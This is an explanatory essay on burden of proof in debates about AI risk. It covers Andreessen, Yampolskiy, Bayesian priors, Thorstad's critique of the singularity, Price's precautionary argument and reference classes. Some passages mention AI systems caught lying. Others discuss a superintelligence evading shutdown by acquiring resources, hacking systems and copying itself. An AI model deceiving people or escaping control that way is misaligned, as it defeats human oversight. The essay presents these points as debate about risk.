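# Who Bears the Burden of Proof in Disputes about AI Trajectories

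## The dispute over AI's course and what a burden of proof is

People who build, study and invest in artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it will advance and how dangerous it will become. They also disagree about whether those who predict a catastrophe must prove that one is coming or those who build the systems must prove that one is not.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, puts the burden on the people who are worried. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break hundreds of interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. They reconstruct Andreessen's argument there as relying on the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, though the models inferred the step that AI doom is an extraordinary claim. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI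 will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He asks those who believe it: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complains that they usually answer that he cannot prove a catastrophe won't happen, and he does not accept that he should have to.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the opposite view. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he argues that developers, like the makers of any other product, must show that their AI is safe, and that safety researchers need not show that it may be dangerous. The proof must cover the AI when it is deployed and for as long as it runs, whatever it learns and wherever people use it. He grants that this is a very high standard, which nobody could meet even for a single pit bull, and thinks the best anyone can hope for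 is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

A duty that nobody can fulfil works as a ban, and Yampolskiy suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Andreessen's demand creates the same problem for the other side, since nobody can test a claim about human extinction by waiting for the result. Each man asks his opponents for a proof they probably cannot give, so it matters a good deal who assigns the burden.

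### What the phrase means in law

In court, "burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of production has to present enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding. If it doesn't, the judge can rule against it immediately. A party with the burden of persuasion has to convince the judge or jury by the end of the case. The standard of proof is how convinced they must be. In common-law countries, a civil claimant normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

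The burden of persuasion decides a case only when the evidence leaves the court undecided. For years, under a US Department of Labor rule, coal miners who claimed benefits for black lung disease won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Greenwich Collieries*, holding that federal procedural law puts the burden of persuasion on the person who claims the benefit. After the ruling, a miner with the same evenly balanced medical evidence would lose.

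Similar rules already bear on AI. Under many countries' laws, a person harmed by an AI system has to prove that somebody acted wrongly or failed to act. The systems' complexity and opacity make this hard to prove, which may shield developers from liability. *Let's think about lowering the burden of proof for liability* sets out a proposal to ease the victim's task. In US drug regulation, by contrast, the burden falls on the company, which must research a new drug, report the risks and wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In *Shifting the burden of proof*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, Akash wanted the same for AI. Akash thought people would be substantially safer if they expected developers to show that their models were safe than if independent auditors had to find the dangers.

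Courts need rules on the burden of proof because they must decide cases even when they are unsure. They also have a settled default, or presumption, which is what people believe or do until someone shows otherwise. By default, the accused goes free and the defendant in a civil case keeps the money. The dispute over AI has no judge, and the parties do not share a default. Yampolskiy would keep a system out of use until its maker has shown it to be safe, while Andreessen would let development go on until somebody shows a danger.

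### Belief, argument and action

Outside the courtroom, people who speak of a "burden of proof" conflate three questions: what to believe, who must argue next in a discussion, and what to do while the matter is unsettled.

Koçak and colleagues find that the disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, stems partly from different beliefs about whether AI's capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Such beliefs come in degrees. Someone who finds the evidence balanced can keep the probability they started with, so no rule is needed to decide which side loses. For beliefs, a "burden" of proof can mean only that one claim starts out less probable than its rival and so needs stronger evidence to become as probable, which is how a Bayesian would read Andreessen's maxim.

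In a discussion, by contrast, the burden passes back and forth. LeCun argued on the podcast that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. An opponent should then answer that argument. Yampolskiy, in a separate episode, replied that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity, but an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) allows no second chance. In a direct exchange, LeCun would then have had to explain why a pattern drawn from recoverable failures should apply to an unrecoverable one. Having to reply does not mean that someone is wrong. Andreessen's questions about testable hypotheses, for example, deserve answers, but a poor answer would not make AI any safer.

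Decisions about action need a default, whatever anyone believes. If a company's tests of a new model for dangerous behaviour are inconclusive, it must still either release the model or hold it back. Yampolskiy would set the default by the precautionary principle, in a version he takes from a sceptical paper by Holm and Harris. It says that where an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, people should take preventive measures even if the causal link is unproven and the harm unlikely. That wording doesn't limit the expense or harm the measures themselves may cause. Andreessen objects partly on these grounds, arguing that a precautionary stance on AI might itself require violence and death on a large scale. A less absolute rule sets a decision threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The threshold falls as the possible harm grows.

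Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Regulators require trials of a new blood-pressure pill even when they do not think it is probably poisonous. Similarly, a person can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want developers to prove safety before release. Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely can also oppose a halt, because they expect it to fail or do more damage than it prevents. The two men's opening statements therefore conflict less directly than they seem to, since Andreessen's maxim is about what to believe and Yampolskiy's rule is about what developers may do.

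Both men move from one question to another. Andreessen calls the worried position unscientific, then a cult, and concludes that such beliefs should not determine "the future of laws and society". Even if he were right about the science, his conclusion about law would need a further argument about the consequences of being mistaken. Yampolskiy treats the legitimacy of the risk as undeniable and calls those who dismiss it deniers. But he concedes that doubts about future superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) should be given the milder name of scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist.

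Both sides are tempted to argue from ignorance. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a second survey also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect sceptical arguments that go from "we do not understand this feature of minds or machines" to "we need not worry". They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow. Likewise, the fact that nobody can rule out a catastrophe does not by itself imply that development must stop.

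### Where a starting estimate comes from

Because there is little direct evidence about the long run, an estimate depends heavily on its prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before taking new evidence into account. People often base a prior on a reference class, the set of past cases they compare the new one to, and on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. This is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as how developers train AI systems and what goals the systems might acquire.

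Andreessen's reference class is new technology since electric lighting. He writes that each important invention set off a moral panic, and he cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that documents these panics. He grants that many technologies also led to bad outcomes. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted such an outcome and, if so, where those people are in the archive. The question is fair because a collection of panics cannot yield a base rate for warnings in general. Yampolskiy compares AI with software, whose record on safety and security he calls abysmal. Like Andreessen, he has picked a class that suits his conclusion.

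### The main positions in late 2026

AI had become much more capable by December 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI system produced a machine-checked proof in October that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came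 from AI's help with the research.

Some people read such results as a sign that progress will be fast and dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In an interview quoted in Prospect magazine, he also said that people are already catching AI systems in lies. The case for alarm does not require such a short timetable. Alex Flint's essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) tries to assume as little as possible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the essay as having four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk; and prudence calls for precaution. The last premise is a rule for action,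 which someone could dispute while accepting the other three.

Others expect AI to be powerful but its effects to arrive slowly. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades as people and organisations adapt. They later published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue for independent evaluation of what companies say their systems can do now. Andreessen is more enthusiastic about AI but has a similar view of its speed. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), he says that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, and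 in a16z's *American Dynamism* (June 2026), he says that many of the biggest barriers are institutional.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a further position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks. Because they expect rapid progress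 on benchmarks, evidence of it no longer counts against them. A critic has to show instead that institutions will fail to slow the effects of growing capability.

Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews from one podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and traced each disagreement to its root. Causal claims made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, and present facts 19%, which is about half the share one would expect from the number of factual premises. Language models classified the disagreements, and the podcast's guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion, but the result is consistent with a dispute in which the two sides can accept the same test scores and still disagree.

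Across all the AI topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, as people do when they think the burden of proof is theirs. A forecast of disaster may also simply take more steps. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, treats this as a reason for doubt. In a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he argues that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of contingencies, and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the disaster. This objection works against a scenario with a single route to disaster, but Yampolskiy replies that there are a great many routes and that blocking one leaves the others open.

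## When one side should have to prove more: probability and the cost of error

Theorists of argument usually start from Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop who wrote on rhetoric in the first half of the nineteenth century. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) sets out his view and the objections to it. For Whately, a presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably true. He thought there was a presumption in favour of an accused person's innocence, an owner's title to property, every existing institution, and prevailing opinion.

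Both sides of the AI dispute can use the presumption against change. It favours Andreessen because a moratorium would change the law, and it favours Yampolskiy because advanced AI would change a great deal more than the law. Whately knew that presumptions could conflict. He wrote that someone who wants to lift a restriction can answer the presumption against change by saying that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", and the restriction's defenders must then show that it is necessary. He offered only common sense for deciding which presumption should prevail. He also argued for a presumption that experts are right, and for an opposing presumption that they are biased towards whatever makes them look superior.

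Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that rules about the burden of proof need an authority to enforce them. A court can rule against a party that fails to meet its burden, but in ordinary argument the only penalty is that the audience stays unconvinced, and nobody has to accept another person's idea of a fair presumption.

Nicholas Rescher later separated the burden of supporting a claim, which falls on whoever makes it, from the burden of replying, which passes to the other side once there is weighty evidence to answer. He thought presumption favours the usual course of things. That is hard to apply to the future of AI, because rapid improvement has been usual for AI systems and survival has been usual for humanity. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, treats a presumption as something one party asks the other to accept provisionally so that the discussion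 can move on. The other party can later withdraw that acceptance by giving a good reason, such as new evidence. Two people arguing about 2040 could agree to presume that current trends will hold for two years and then look again, though their agreement would not be evidence about 2040.

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) explain why an uneven burden can seem both sensible and unfair by distinguishing having enough evidence for a view from having to present it. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct need not argue for it, while someone who denies it should, because this saves everyone time. Yet both need evidence for what they believe. Aijaz and her colleagues argue that requiring more evidence from one side makes sense only when the inquiry serves some further purpose, such as deciding what to do. For example, someone considering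 an action that would be extremely risky if a claim were false should have more evidence for the claim than someone who is merely curious.

### How much evidence an improbable claim needs

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a similar distinction in 2007. A court must make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, and it may not matter whether they reach a particular threshold. Hahn and Oaksford accused argumentation theorists of a "hasty transference" of legal concepts to everyday talk.

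*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends the transfer from law to everyday argument with an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. If M remains in doubt, M keeps the money and B wins without saying a word. So a burden of persuasion can exist without a court. However, M has a decision to make, and Hahn and Oaksford would expect a burden in that kind of case. The burden can also move easily. If Yampolskiy asks a government for a moratorium and the government remains in doubt, development continues, but if a company has to ask the same government for a licence, the same doubt keeps its system off the market.

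Where only belief is at stake, Bayes' rule can replace the idea of a burden. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the prior probability written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose one person gives a claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. To reach even odds, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Someone who starts at 1 in 5, or odds of 1 to 4, needs a ratio of only 4. To be 95% sure, the first person needs a ratio of about 19,000 and the second needs 76.

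Suppose one person gives a claim a 0.1% chance of being true and another gives it 20%. If both then see evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the first should move to about 1% and the second to 71%. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake or ignored the evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence this strong would multiply the odds by 1,000 and bring even the first person to about 50%. Three high scores by one model on similar tests may be little better than one, however, because they aren't independent.

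Evidence that both sides expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change either side's view. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, has gone sixty years without empirical validation. For most of those years no AI could do AI research, so even people who believed in an eventual explosion did not expect one yet. The long wait is therefore weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence if AI systems did most of the research for years and progress did not speed up.

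### Which claim is extraordinary?

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence fits this arithmetic if "extraordinary" means that a claim has a low prior probability, but it doesn't help us find that probability. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim in *Broca's Brain* (1979) while discussing paranormal claims. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which let others apply the maxim to any idea that went against majority opinion. In 2008, for example, two critics used it against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago, although there was a good deal of physical evidence for an impact. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had defined "extraordinary" as "unexpected", but people differ in what they expect.

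Deming finds a better definition in David Hume's eighteenth-century essay on miracles. A claim is extraordinary if a huge number of observations directly contradict it. Hume's example was a piece of lead hanging unsupported in the air. The observations must be of the same kind of thing that the claim is about. Before the aeroplane, people had watched heavy objects fall countless times, but those objects had no wings or engines, so the claim that a flying machine was possible was new but not extraordinary.

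Neither side's main claim about superintelligence is extraordinary by this test, since nobody has seen a superintelligent system either obey people or destroy them. But Deming's test is too strict. He says that a claim of heat from cold fusion would be extraordinary only if many identical experiments had failed. Physicists can have good theoretical reasons to think a result very unlikely before anyone has tried that exact apparatus. Deming also measures extraordinary evidence by counting observations, so he would require a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh a million of falling lead. The likelihood ratio is a better measure, because one carefully controlled experiment can be stronger evidence than a thousand casual sightings.

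A claim and its exact denial cannot both be improbable, but people in this dispute seldom defend exact denials. "AI will kill everyone by 2035" and "no AI will ever escape its developers' control" could both deserve a very low prior, and refuting one would barely support the other. The maxim helps Andreessen only if AI doom has a very low prior, a premise the language models had to supply when they reconstructed his argument. He would need a reason for that prior, and people usually get one from comparison cases.

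### The burden on those who predict explosive growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, does define the word, as having a low prior probability, and applies it to one prediction. The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their growth will accelerate, and they will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, causing a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that advocates of the hypothesis bear the burden of showing that such growth will happen, and that they have not met it. He does not claim that it is physically impossible.

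The strength of the claim depends on the type of growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Advocates usually mean hyperbolic growth, which is faster still, with the growth rate itself rising as the quantity grows. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad cites world population as a warning. It grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

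Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow down too. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Chips run into physical limits, because their transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear improvements in performance.

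He then examines the arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His support is the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to be made. Bostrom's model uses a formula:

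rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort people or machines put in, and recalcitrance is the effort each further gain requires. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of hardware and software. In that case, recalcitrance must fall as capacity rises. Once the AI supplies the effort itself, effort rises while recalcitrance falls, and growth becomes hyperbolic. But the historical effort rose eighteenfold, which Thorstad takes to show that recalcitrance has been increasing.

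This is a good case against being confident of an explosion. But Thorstad gives no figure for the prior, so it is less clear how low it should be, and nobody can say how much evidence would meet the burden. There is also some risk of double counting. If hyperbolic growth gets a low prior because it rarely lasts, that prior already partly reflects bottlenecks and scarce ideas, which largely explain why it rarely lasts. Neither should then lower the prior again by the full amount.

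Diminishing returns also don't settle the matter by themselves. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's capability doubles the research it can do, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Ideas get harder to find, but each doubling still takes only three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, each takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows. Progress speeds up only if research output grows faster than the difficulty. Real research also needs chips and experiments, which may not double along with the AI's capability, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks bears directly on whether output can grow that fast.

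Thorstad's evidence on performance also has a weakness. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. However, it is debatable whether an AI that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

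*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, replies to Thorstad and other recent critics. It separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. If that is right, Thorstad has placed the burden of proof on a claim that people worried about AI do not need. He partly anticipates this reply by commending arguments for existential risk that do not rely on the singularity. But he thinks these arguments must still show that a slowly emerging AI could gain control over everyone else, that it would have the means to destroy humanity, and that people need to act now rather than leave the problem to better-informed successors.

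*From AGI to ASI* (2026) agrees with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, because finite systems usually slow down well before any singularity. But it adds that nobody knows where the slowdown begins when AI automates AI research, which has only just started. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. This estimate is evidence that the feedback exists. A doubled pace is far short of Bostrom's curve, but it makes the prediction less extraordinary than it was when Thorstad wrote.

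### When a small probability is enough to act on

Someone could accept everything Thorstad says about belief and still ask whether a low probability is low enough to ignore. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if that is more than C:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

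So C/L is the decision threshold. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is 0.1%. In a study discussed later, sceptics put the probability at roughly 0.12% and worried experts at roughly 20%. Both estimates are above the threshold and justify acting, so the two groups can stop arguing about the probability. If the loss is only 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%, and their disagreement matters because only the higher estimate justifies acting.

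A similar calculation can explain why courts set a high standard of proof. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above ten in eleven, or about 91%. The philosopher Richard Rudner extended this reasoning to science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

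Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid jailing the innocent. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists have the same responsibility as everyone else to consider the consequences of their errors.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes Douglas at length and builds an argument about AI on her view. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He infers that when one error would do more harm than the other, the two sides should not bear equal burdens of proof. Because people cannot learn about a new kind of risk by trial and error, he argues, they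 should listen to relevant experts even when the advice is unwelcome. Some of AI's leading scientists warn of an existential catastrophe, and wrongly dismissing them could lead to eight billion deaths. Price concludes that it should take very little evidence to treat the risk as serious and extremely strong evidence to set it aside, and that anyone who wants to set it aside has to allow for the chance that they are wrong.

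Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

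In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called the warnings fearmongering. Price objects that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with the confidence that so large a risk requires. His argument works well against the editorial because thinking about a risk takes little effort, so C is small and even a small p is enough to justify it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise holds that discussing the singularity is justified even if its probability is very low.

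The argument gives weaker support to expensive measures. Price's slogan mentions the size of the bang, but the threshold depends equally on the cost of the precaution. A 1-in-10-million chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 800 lives, counting only people now alive. Avoiding that loss would easily justify funding a research institute, but not closing down an industry whose products might save more people than that every year. Price's reasoning supports a moratorium only if one gives great weight to future generations or thinks the probability is much higher than 1 in 10 million.

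### Objections to the low bar

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make the expected value favour paying. The threshold, C/L, shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit.

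Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection. He answers that any practical response must rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The first answer is weaker, since he grants that there are major figures on both sides. On the second, even the sceptical figure of 0.12% is about 1 in 830, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events. But if his case rests on estimates between 0.1% and 20%, he does not need the aviation standard of 1 in 10 million, and a bar that low would mean taking seriously many more alarms that deserve to be ignored. His reply also doesn't work against someone who gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance. Price would first have to persuade them that the figure is too low.

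A person can also resist the mugger by noting that bigger promises are usually less credible. If the probability falls as fast as the promised reward rises, the expected value does not grow. This argument does not remove the worry about AI, because the people who warn of extinction have an account of how it would happen, which others can examine, and did not simply raise the stakes until someone listened.

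Precautions that do large harm of their own raise a harder problem. The simple threshold assumes that a precaution costs C, removes the whole risk and has no other effects. Let it remove only a fraction f of the risk and cause an expected harm H. It is then worth taking if:

p > (C + H) / (f × L)

With L at 1,000 times C, a precaution that only halves the risk has a threshold of 0.2%, so the sceptic's 0.12% no longer justifies it. The sceptic's figure also falls short if the precaution removes the whole risk but has a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing an equally large catastrophe itself, because H is then half of C and the threshold rises to 0.15%. A moratorium could do harm by delaying medical advances, by giving the lead to a less careful country, or through the violence that Andreessen fears enforcement would require. If both the precaution and its absence could lead to catastrophe, Price's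 principle lowers the bar for both sides and favours neither.

He does not reply to this in his essay, and he has little need to, because his recommendations are mild. He asks influential scientific institutions to remind everyone of the basic principles of risk management, and he wants people worried about present harms to work with those worried about future ones. Anyone who uses his argument to support a ban has to add an estimate of H.

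People also disagree about which option counts as doing nothing. A company may see releasing the next model on schedule as carrying on as normal and a delay as the intervention, while a regulator who has to sign an approval sees withholding the signature as doing nothing. The threshold compares p × L with C whichever option people call the default. Price makes a related point in reply to the complaint that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He says that estimates in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing "is simply one option amongst others".

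That reply prevents either side from claiming that its preferred default needs no defence. But the reply doesn't help much if the estimates are so rough that they fall on both sides of the threshold. The outcome then does depend on who has to ask for permission, as it did for Wigmore's investor.

### How popular arguments against AI risk fare

Most arguments against worrying about AI dispute some part of the threshold formula, though they seldom mention probabilities. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three such arguments from newspapers, magazines and blogs, wrote them out as premises and conclusions, and tested each step. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. They are not neutral judges, since Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a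 pause in AI development. But their reconstructions make it easy to check where they and the critics disagree.

The most common complaint, made in *Nature*'s editorial and in a blog post by Thorstad, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In terms of the formula, this means that worrying does more harm than it seems to. The complaint holds only if the talk causes the harm that critics attribute to it, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it does. Investment in generative AI did soar in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Politicians also continued to act on present problems. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while attention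 to extinction increased. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some distraction, because time and money spent on one problem are not always available for another. Much of their case is that the critics have not proved cause and effect, which settles the matter only if the critics bear the burden of proof.

Other critics say that the real danger is human weakness, such as carelessness, malice or believing the hype. Since society already has reasons to guard against these, they argue, it need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover, because special precautions would add little to ordinary ones. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most. They add that a disaster might happen without any such weakness, if many researchers each acted reasonably but no one saw how their results would combine. If critics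 count this as human weakness too, they must count every technological accident, and their advice to reduce human weakness becomes too general to use.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people will have chances to stop a dangerous machine. His advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Others add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour, and that people could switch it off if it misbehaved. These are reasons to lower p. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, by definition, would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could acquire resources, break into computer systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds such a system, but doubt that developers would recognise when to stop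 or agree to do so. No leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

The reply about the off switch depends heavily on the definition. It shows that people could not control a system with all those powers, but leaves open whether such a system would arrive suddenly, or at all. Thorstad's doubts about growth are relevant here. If AI improves gradually, people may encounter many systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped, which would make the checkpoints more useful. The argument from checkpoints is therefore stronger if one already accepts Thorstad's case.

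## How the choice of comparison cases decides the starting estimate

Thorstad gives hyperbolic growth a low prior partly because such growth has rarely lasted. Someone who picked other past cases would start from a different prior, because every event belongs to many classes and the same outcome can be common in one and rare in another. There is often no agreed way to tell which class to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

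The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an English person with tuberculosis should live there. Looking only at English people with tuberculosis would be better, but there may be very few of them on the island. If we keep narrowing the group to match more facts about the patient, eventually only the patient is left in it.

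Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that no theory of probability avoids the reference class problem. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since they have to say in which class. But people who define it as a degree of belief must also decide which frequencies to fit if they want their beliefs to match the evidence. Hájek answers that a probability is always relative to some condition. There is one probability that the patient will improve given that they are English and another given that they have tuberculosis, and neither is the real one. This resolves a philosophical puzzle but doesn't tell the patient which probability to use in deciding whether to go.

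The estimated probability of catastrophe could be tiny if we class AI as a new technology and large if we class it as a more capable rival. Two people who give these different estimates may still agree about every past case.

### Where the outside view helps

The advice to start from a reference class comes from psychology. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, found that people rely mainly on the details of the case at hand, even when they are scanty and unreliable, and neglect how similar cases turned out. This is why plans overrun. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. A planner can allow for such problems without foreseeing them by asking how long similar buildings usually take.

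*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making in 1976. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess. The team finished about eight years later. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams "was surely a fluke" and that a well-chosen comparison class gives only a rough idea of the answer.

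Better evidence comes from large construction projects. British transport planners have used reference classes to adjust cost estimates since 2004, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 major projects and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after Britain introduced the method. Overruns are measured against the estimate, so the estimates may have become more accurate without the projects costing any less, but accuracy is what a forecaster wants. The method can also fail, and *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* examines its inaccuracy.

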